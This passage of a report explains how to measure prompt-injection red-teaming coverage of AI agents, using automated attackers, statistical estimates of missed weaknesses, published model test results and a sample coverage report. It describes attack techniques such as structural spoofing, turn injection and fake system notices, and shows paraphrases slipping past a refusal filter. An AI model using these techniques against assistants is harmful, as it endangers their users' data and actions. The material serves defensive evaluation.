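If one injection claims authority and sets a deadline, and another claims authority and uses a foreign language, they share one of three techniques, so the distance between them is 0.67. The average distance between two successful injections was 0.75 for AUTOPI, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for CtH. AUTOPI's average is higher partly because its injections have fewer technique labels, and small sets overlap less often.

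Embedding distance needs no labels, so it can register differences that a taxonomy leaves out:

distance = 1 − x · y

Here x and y are the embeddings of two injections, each scaled to length 1. The distance depends on the embedding model, and an attacker can raise it with irrelevant text, as RL-Hammer did. A developer can use embedding distance to check a technique count, but an attacker rewarded for it will probably learn to exploit it.

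### Why the weakest class matters

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so resisting most techniques does little to protect the assistant. Suppose it withstands attacks in 95% of scenarios for each of five attack classes, but in only 40% for a sixth, structural spoofing. Its average is about 86%, yet an attacker who uses only structural spoofing will succeed in 60% of scenarios. If a test leaves out that class, the assistant's worst measured result will be 95%.

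Even 40% may be too optimistic, because an attacker who tries all six classes of attack may break some of the scenarios that withstand structural spoofing.

A general search doesn't necessarily find the class of attack that a system resists least. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general adaptive attacker with up to 150 attempts failed in 60% of the tool-use scenarios. The attacker failed in only 36% when Google restricted it to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing.

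The restriction more than halved the attacker's options but raised the share of scenarios it broke from 40% to 64%. Presumably the general attacker could also have used turn injection, so its lower success rate suggests that it didn't explore the technique thoroughly. A tester should run a separate search for each class, with its own budget, in addition to a general one. For the office assistant, six searches of 150 attempts would take 900 attempts per scenario, so the tester may have to use fewer scenarios.

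Google now rewards its automated attacker for finding new manipulation techniques, not just new wordings. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so other testers can't compare their results with Google's.

### Training a defence on varied attacks

Developers also train the next model on successful attacks, and if the collection is narrow, the model may learn to resist only one technique. Shi and colleagues warn that a model trained on handwritten attacks may fail to resist unseen ones, even in the same scenario.

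In the PIPETTE study, He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 AgentDyn scenarios, saved every successful injection, and trained the target model on each attacker's collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy actions from runs without an injection. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

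The researchers tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three attacks absent from the training data. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate chat formatting, and the other two were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per scenario. The table gives the number of scenarios broken by the most successful attack. The last column shows results for PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Target and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
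|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both Qwen and Llama, but its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. For Qwen, PISmith supplied 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. PISmith's collection produced a much weaker defence with reinforcement learning and a slightly stronger one with supervised fine-tuning. For Llama, PISmith supplied 1,783 attacks and RL-Hammer 1,671, and PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence with both training methods.

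He and colleagues suspect that the extra attacks repeated the same strategies. PIPETTE's attacker avoids this with a reward for attacks that its earlier successes don't explain:

coverage reward = success × (1 − ES)

Success is 1 or 0. The explainability score (ES) ranges from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when known strategies fully explain how the attack works. A language model first describes each successful attack without its task-specific details, and a statistical method reduces these descriptions to 32 shared strategies. A judge then rates how well the most relevant strategies explain a new attack. The program updates the strategies every 25 training steps, so a newly discovered technique soon stops earning the bonus. Unlike AUTOPI, the attacker doesn't start from a fixed list, so it can earn credit for a technique that no taxonomy contains.

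The study's small sample limits the comparison with RL-Hammer and PISmith. Three of the four differences are only one or two scenarios. Even the largest gap, 19 to 11, could arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two collections were equally good. The researchers also chose the 40 scenarios from those in which fixed attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen model, so the rates don't apply to AgentDojo as a whole. Both models are small, and an attacker with a larger budget might have broken more scenarios.

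PIPETTE's advantage is larger and appears in all four setups. Its collections were also the largest, at 8,299 attacks for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from variety rather than quantity. He et al. haven't checked the explainability scores against human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow coverage was the only cause of the weaker defences.

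A low attack success rate can also mean that training has made the model less capable, since an agent that fails at ordinary tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Llama completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only 16.5% after supervised fine-tuning on PISmith's attacks. After fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks, it completed 29.9%, so a greater loss of ability does not explain why it resisted attacks better than the model trained on PISmith's.

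Other studies suggest that variety matters. In one that Damianakis and Psounis cite, adding training attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on AUTOPI's attacks, so it is still untested whether its wider coverage produces a better defence. The fairest comparison would use equal numbers of attacks from a narrow and a broad collection. Dabas and colleagues did this for jailbreaks and found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the training data covered a wider range of skills.

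## Estimating what was missed and reporting the results

Coverage figures show which listed routes and techniques a test reached, but not how many weaknesses it missed there. A tester who has found 40 weaknesses in the office assistant may have missed five or five hundred others. How often each known weakness turned up gives some evidence about how many are left.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct weaknesses found against the number of tests run. It usually rises steeply at first, because common weaknesses turn up early. It flattens once most successful attacks exploit weaknesses already found.

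The shape of the curve depends on what the tester counts as one weakness. For the office assistant, a tester might count each combination of source, action and technique class that worked at least once. The curve would keep rising if every new wording counted as a separate weakness, because almost every success would be a discovery, and it would flatten almost immediately if all attacks through email counted as one.

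A flat curve can also mean that the attacker has stopped producing new kinds of attack. When AUTOPI only rewrote its starting attack, it found no new techniques after the first 100 attempts per scenario, although its broader search found 12 other techniques that worked on the same target.

### The Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, pointed out that software testers and ecologists face the same problem. Ecologists who sample insects in a rain forest catch some species many times and miss many rare ones, and they have statistical methods for estimating what they missed. Böhme treats each test as an insect and the behaviour it reveals as its species. For a language model, it makes sense to treat each run as a separate insect, because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

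Suppose 500 random tests of the office assistant reveal 40 distinct weaknesses. Twelve of them turned up once, eight turned up twice, and the other 20 turned up at least three times. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds a new weakness is:

U = f₁ / n = 12 / 500 = 2.4%

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of weaknesses found exactly once. The estimate works because any of the 500 tests, if run last, would have discovered something new only if no other test had found the same weakness, which is true of 12 tests. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few weaknesses. A common approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 4.5%.

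Chao1, a formula named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower estimate of the total number of weaknesses:

total ≥ 40 + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 144 / 16 = 49

The new term, f₂, is the number of weaknesses found exactly twice. If the tests found many weaknesses only once and few twice, they probably missed many others. In this example, the tests missed at least nine weaknesses and found at most about 82% of the total.

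Ecologists also use these numbers to extend the discovery curve. By the standard formula, another 500 tests would find about seven more weaknesses, and the chance of finding a new one on the next test would by then have fallen to about 0.6%. A developer can use this forecast to decide whether more random testing is worth the money.

The total can be far above 49. Suppose the assistant also had 1,000 weaknesses that each appear in one random test in ten million. The 500 tests would have only a 5% chance of finding any of them, so the results would almost certainly look the same. The 2.4% would still be about right, since random tests would hardly ever trigger those weaknesses, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find one.

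Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs with a conventional fuzzer called AFL, running it for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of tests grew. But conventional fuzzers can run far more tests than are usually possible with AI agents, where testers often have to work with hundreds or thousands of runs. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day at the time.

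### When the attacker adapts

Both estimates assume that every test is an independent draw from the same set of possible tests. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption because it chooses each attack in response to earlier results.

An attacker that repeats whatever works makes the assistant look almost fully explored. Suppose it finds that a fake system notice in an email works and uses it for all 70 of its successes. The tester has then found a single weakness 70 times. Because no weakness was found exactly once, the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero.

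An attacker that avoids repetition has the opposite effect. ASPIRE, for example, instructs one of its experts not to repeat successful combinations. If 500 tests of this kind found 40 weaknesses once each, the Good-Turing estimate would be 8%. Chao1 would require dividing by zero, so statisticians use a variant for such cases:

total ≥ 40 + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 40 + (40 × 39) / 2 = 820

For the random tests above, the same variant gives 47, close to the original 49. The jump to 820 comes from the attacker's rule against repetition, and the assistant could be the same in both cases.

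AFL also adapts, since it favours inputs that led to new behaviour, and Böhme found that the resulting error shrank as testing continued. This is weak evidence that the error would also shrink with a language model trained to make attacks succeed, because the model may settle on one technique and stop trying others.

The safest solution is to split the budget. In one part, a program picks the source, action, technique and user request at random, and the attacker model writes a single injection without seeing earlier results. The tester calculates the estimates from these runs alone. The tester uses the rest of the budget for an adaptive search and reports its results separately. If the search finds many weaknesses that the random tests missed, the random tests covered too narrow a range of attacks.

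### What zero successes show

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and none succeeds. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For n attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

The limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way, against the same version of the assistant. It also assumes that the judge detects every successful attack. If the judge detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

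In practice, attempts are often not independent. If the 300 attempts are ten repetitions of each of 30 attacks, and each attack either always works or never does, the tester has only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%.

A single route can also be weak even when the overall limit is low. With 15 attempts on each of the office assistant's twenty routes, zero successes support an average rate below 1%, but the limit for any single route is 18%. To show that each route is below 1%, the tester would need 299 failures and no successes on every route, or 5,980 failures in total.

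A zero success rate on one surface also doesn't imply a zero rate on another. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time across 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer who had seen only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk in the graphical interface. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced it.

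*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how Good-Turing gives another limit when no attack has succeeded. For the office assistant, a tester could count every distinct outcome of a run as a species, whether or not it is harmful. If six outcomes appeared exactly once in 500 runs, the estimated chance that the next run produces a new outcome is about 1.2%. A successful attack would be a new outcome, so its estimated chance can't be higher than that. The 3/n shortcut gives a tighter limit of 0.6%, but the Good-Turing figure also indicates that the assistant is still doing things the tester hasn't seen before.

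### What Anthropic publishes

Developers' reports on new models give different amounts of detail about the tests behind a success rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives separate results for several surfaces. The table shows the results with extended thinking on.

| Surface | Attacker | Budget | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
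| Coding | Shade, trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Shade, trained directly on the test scenarios | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |
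| New set of 28 IPI scenarios | 1,130 saved attacks | Up to 15 attempts | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Attacks on coding and computer use succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt. The coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, while the computer use successes all came from one, so the coding weakness is more general.

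Anthropic tested Opus 5 with a coding attacker that had trained against earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better, as one did against GPT-5.6. But Shade had practised on the test scenarios, which few real attackers could do.

The zero in the browser test comes from 1,290 attempts. If they were all independent, the upper limit would be about 0.2%. But the ten attempts in each scenario probably have a lot in common, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to 2.3%. This limit applies to the product with its strongest safeguards and to attacks like those in the test.

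Anthropic does not break down these results by technique or by the action the attacker wanted. A developer building the office assistant can see that the model resists most injections in a browser, but cannot tell whether forged tool results work better than claims of authority, or whether saving a memory is easier to trigger than sending an email. Earlier system cards also included results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when Anthropic released the card.

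Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But in tests of malicious requests to agents, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models compared. Reports should therefore present results from the two kinds of test separately.

### What Google and OpenAI publish

Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on the coverage and adversarial robustness of its misuse safeguards. Google divides both into cybersecurity and weapons, such as chemical and biological ones. These sections deal with users who seek dangerous help, so "coverage" there means something different from coverage of an assistant's injection routes.

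Unlike Anthropic, Google reports a separate result for one injection technique, turn injection, based on up to 150 attempts per scenario. But Google keeps its list of techniques private, so outsiders can't tell how many others it tested or which one worked best.

OpenAI's main public account of its attacker is the GPT-Red work, which includes success rates, sample conversations with injections and details of the attacker's training. Wallace and colleagues state that OpenAI's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning their scores are too close to perfect to show further progress. Anthropic stopped reporting results on an external benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, for the same reason. As developers replace public tests with private attackers, their results become more informative about their own models but harder to compare with other developers' results.

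OpenAI also reports overall robustness percentages. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones, which means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed. If that is the rate per attempt, an attacker with 15 tries could break anywhere from 3% of scenarios, if the weaknesses are concentrated in a few, to 35%, if they are spread evenly over all of them.

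Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the IPI scenarios show a similar gap. The attack success rate was 3.1% for a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference shouldn't favour Claude, but the choice of saved attacks could still favour some models over others.

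### The same model in different tests

Independent tests can use the same attacks on every developer's models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, adds injections based on real attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor publishes a 95% margin of error with each result.

| Target's model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
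|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins show that the test clearly separates Opus 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but not Gemini 4 Argon from GPT-6 Astra. The margins may be too narrow, however. The percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which could be 42 cases run five times each. If so, runs of the same case are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger.

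PromptArmor and Anthropic both report results for Claude Opus 5. Without added safeguards, attacks on the model succeeded in 0.2% of attempts on the IPI scenarios, about 0.5% in coding and computer use, and 3.7% in the browser, compared with 10.0% in FrontierBreach. PromptArmor ran its models at medium effort, and the attacks and tasks also differed, so none of these figures is the true success rate of attacks on the model. The developer of an office assistant should give most weight to the test whose sources, tools and safeguards are most like the assistant's own.

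### Reporting by category

Many companies organise security reports around public lists of risks. The best known for language models is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by a software security non-profit. Its 2025 edition lists prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, improper output handling, excessive agency (giving an application more power than it needs), system prompt leakage, retrieval weaknesses, misinformation and unbounded consumption.

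MITRE ATLAS, a longer catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, groups attackers' techniques by what they accomplish, such as gaining initial access or getting data out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

These lists give teams a shared vocabulary and can remind a tester of a forgotten risk, but their categories are far broader than the routes through an application. All 20 of the office assistant's routes fall under prompt injection in the OWASP list. One calendar invitation that makes the assistant email a salary file to a stranger involves three OWASP categories: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. A single test could therefore count towards three categories while 19 routes remain untested.

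A tick is also ambiguous. It may mean that the tester planned a test in the category, that at least one test ran, or that every attack failed. Even in the last case, the tick shows only that the assistant resisted those particular attacks. Replacing the tick with the numbers of attempted and successful attacks removes most of the ambiguity.

### A tick that disappears under paraphrasing

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) shows how easily an application can earn a tick. Maiorano sent 17 fixed attacks from five of the ten OWASP categories to four small test programs with different defences. One program had a refusal filter that looked for eight patterns, such as a request to ignore previous instructions. Another had usage limits, including a cap of five requests per second. The table shows how many signs of a weakness the scanner found, which can exceed the number of attacks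 because the scanner sent each attack to several addresses.

| OWASP category | Attacks | No defence | Refusal filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

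The refusal filter did much worse on a larger set of attacks than in this table, where it alone appears to solve prompt injection and system prompt leakage. Maiorano tested 60 attacks and five paraphrases of each, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter blocked 20% of the original prompt injections and 5% of the paraphrases. For system prompt leakage, it blocked 25% of the originals and none of the paraphrases.

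Most of the drop in the filter's apparent protection came before any paraphrasing. With the filter on, the six fixed prompt injections produced no findings, but the filter blocked only four of the 20 in the larger set. The fixed attacks happened to contain phrases that the filter recognised. Paraphrasing then removed most of the remaining protection, which is not surprising because Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original trigger words.

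The zeros in the column for usage limits are misleading in another way. That program had no filter against prompt injection, but the scanner sent requests so quickly that it hit the rate limit, and the program rejected the later attacks before they could work. In the larger experiment, fast requests made the usage limits seem to block 98% to 100% of attacks. When Maiorano slowed the requests, the limits blocked none. A tester should report rejected requests separately and repeat them more slowly.

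Three features of the main tests limit what the study shows about real applications. The test programs contain no language model, so an attack that gets past the filter has not necessarily achieved anything. The samples are small, with only eight original attacks for system prompt leakage, and all the paraphrases came from one model. In an additional test with a real Gemini model behind the filter, the block rates were identical, which Maiorano interprets as showing that the model's own safety training made no measurable difference. But that test counted only responses with a fixed phrase or an error code as refusals, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

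The other five OWASP categories need different kinds of tests. Supply chain weaknesses, for example, can be in a software package that no prompt will reach. A report should list such categories as untested, because readers may assume a missing category is safe.

### What testing tools record

Open-source tools save much of the information a report needs. Microsoft's PyRIT stores each conversation's prompts and replies in a database, with the converters applied and the scores given. Nvidia's scanner, Garak, runs sets of prepared attacks called probes and saves each attempt. It also keeps a separate log of the successful attempts and summarises the results by probe and by detector, the program that looks for a bad reply.

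Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, generates attacks for chosen types of risk and delivers them with chosen techniques. Its reports show how many tests passed and failed for each type of risk and can group the results under OWASP, MITRE ATLAS or NIST headings.

By default, these tools summarise the tests they ran, so their percentages leave out anything the tester never configured. A scan that sends 1,000 attacks through the office assistant's chat box may produce a long report with no entries for calendar invitations. The tester has to compare the logs with the map of the application to find the gaps. Updating a tool can also add or remove attacks, which can change the pass rate even when the assistant hasn't changed.

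### A coverage report for the office assistant

The following report describes an imaginary test of the office assistant. It uses the 500 random tests from the earlier example and counts one weakness for each combination of source, action and technique class that worked.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | 1–4 December 2026 |
| Target | Office assistant 4.2, with a fixed version of its language model, nine tools and the system prompt of 24 November |
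| Safeguards | Injection detector on; the simulated user approves every confirmation request |
| Map | Version 3, with five sources, four action tools and 20 routes; leaves out subject lines, event titles and file names |
| Attacker | One fixed attacker model with access to the tool specification |
| Budget | 2,066 runs: 554 random tests, 300 follow-up tests and 1,212 attempts by an adaptive search |
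| Test for success | A program looks for the harmful change in the application |
| Manual checks | All 110 successes in the random tests confirmed; no missed success among 100 failed runs |
| OWASP categories | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency; the other seven untested |

The next table gives the number of successes and attempts on each route in the random tests.

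| Untrusted source | Send email | Create event | Edit document | Save memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | 11 of 31 | 8 of 27 | 3 of 24 | 9 of 29 |
| Calendar entries | 9 of 28 | 10 of 30 | 2 of 25 | 7 of 26 |
| Shared documents | 6 of 27 | 4 of 26 | 12 of 33 | 5 of 28 |
| Web pages | 4 of 29 | 3 of 25 | Untested | 0 of 27 |
| Attachments | 8 of 30 | 4 of 26 | Untested | 5 of 29 |

On the two untested routes, 54 runs had no open document, so the editing tool could not work. The tester excluded these runs, which leaves 500 valid tests.

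| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Routes exercised | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Routes with a success in the random tests | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| ASR by attempt in the random tests | 110 of 500 (22%; 95% range about 18% to 26%) |
| Distinct weaknesses in the random tests | 40 |
| Chance that the next random test finds a new weakness | About 2.4% |
| Lower estimate of all weaknesses within reach of the random tests | 49 |
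| Follow-up tests from web pages to saved memory | 0 of 300 (below about 1% with 95% confidence) |
| Adaptive search, up to 150 attempts per scenario | 16 of 18 scenarios broken, including the one from web pages to saved memory |

The report also lists what the tester left out:

- Editing a document after reading a web page or an attachment.
- Images in email bodies, shared documents and web pages, and audio in attachments. The random tests used text in all five sources and images only in attachments, which covers 6 of the 10 possible combinations of source and medium.
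- All four routes from a saved memory to an action in a later session.
- Attacks over several turns, instructions split between two sources, and images or recordings altered without readable words.
- Attempts to disrupt the service or run up its costs.

The two results for web pages and saved memory are compatible. Random attacks on that route rarely or never work, but an attacker who could learn from each failure found one that worked. If the report had included only the 300 failures, the developer might have left the route open.

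The developer can easily close the gap in document editing by repeating the 54 excluded runs with a user request that opens a document first. If the assistant's language model changes before then, the tester should also repeat the random tests, because the success rates in this report apply only to version 4.2.
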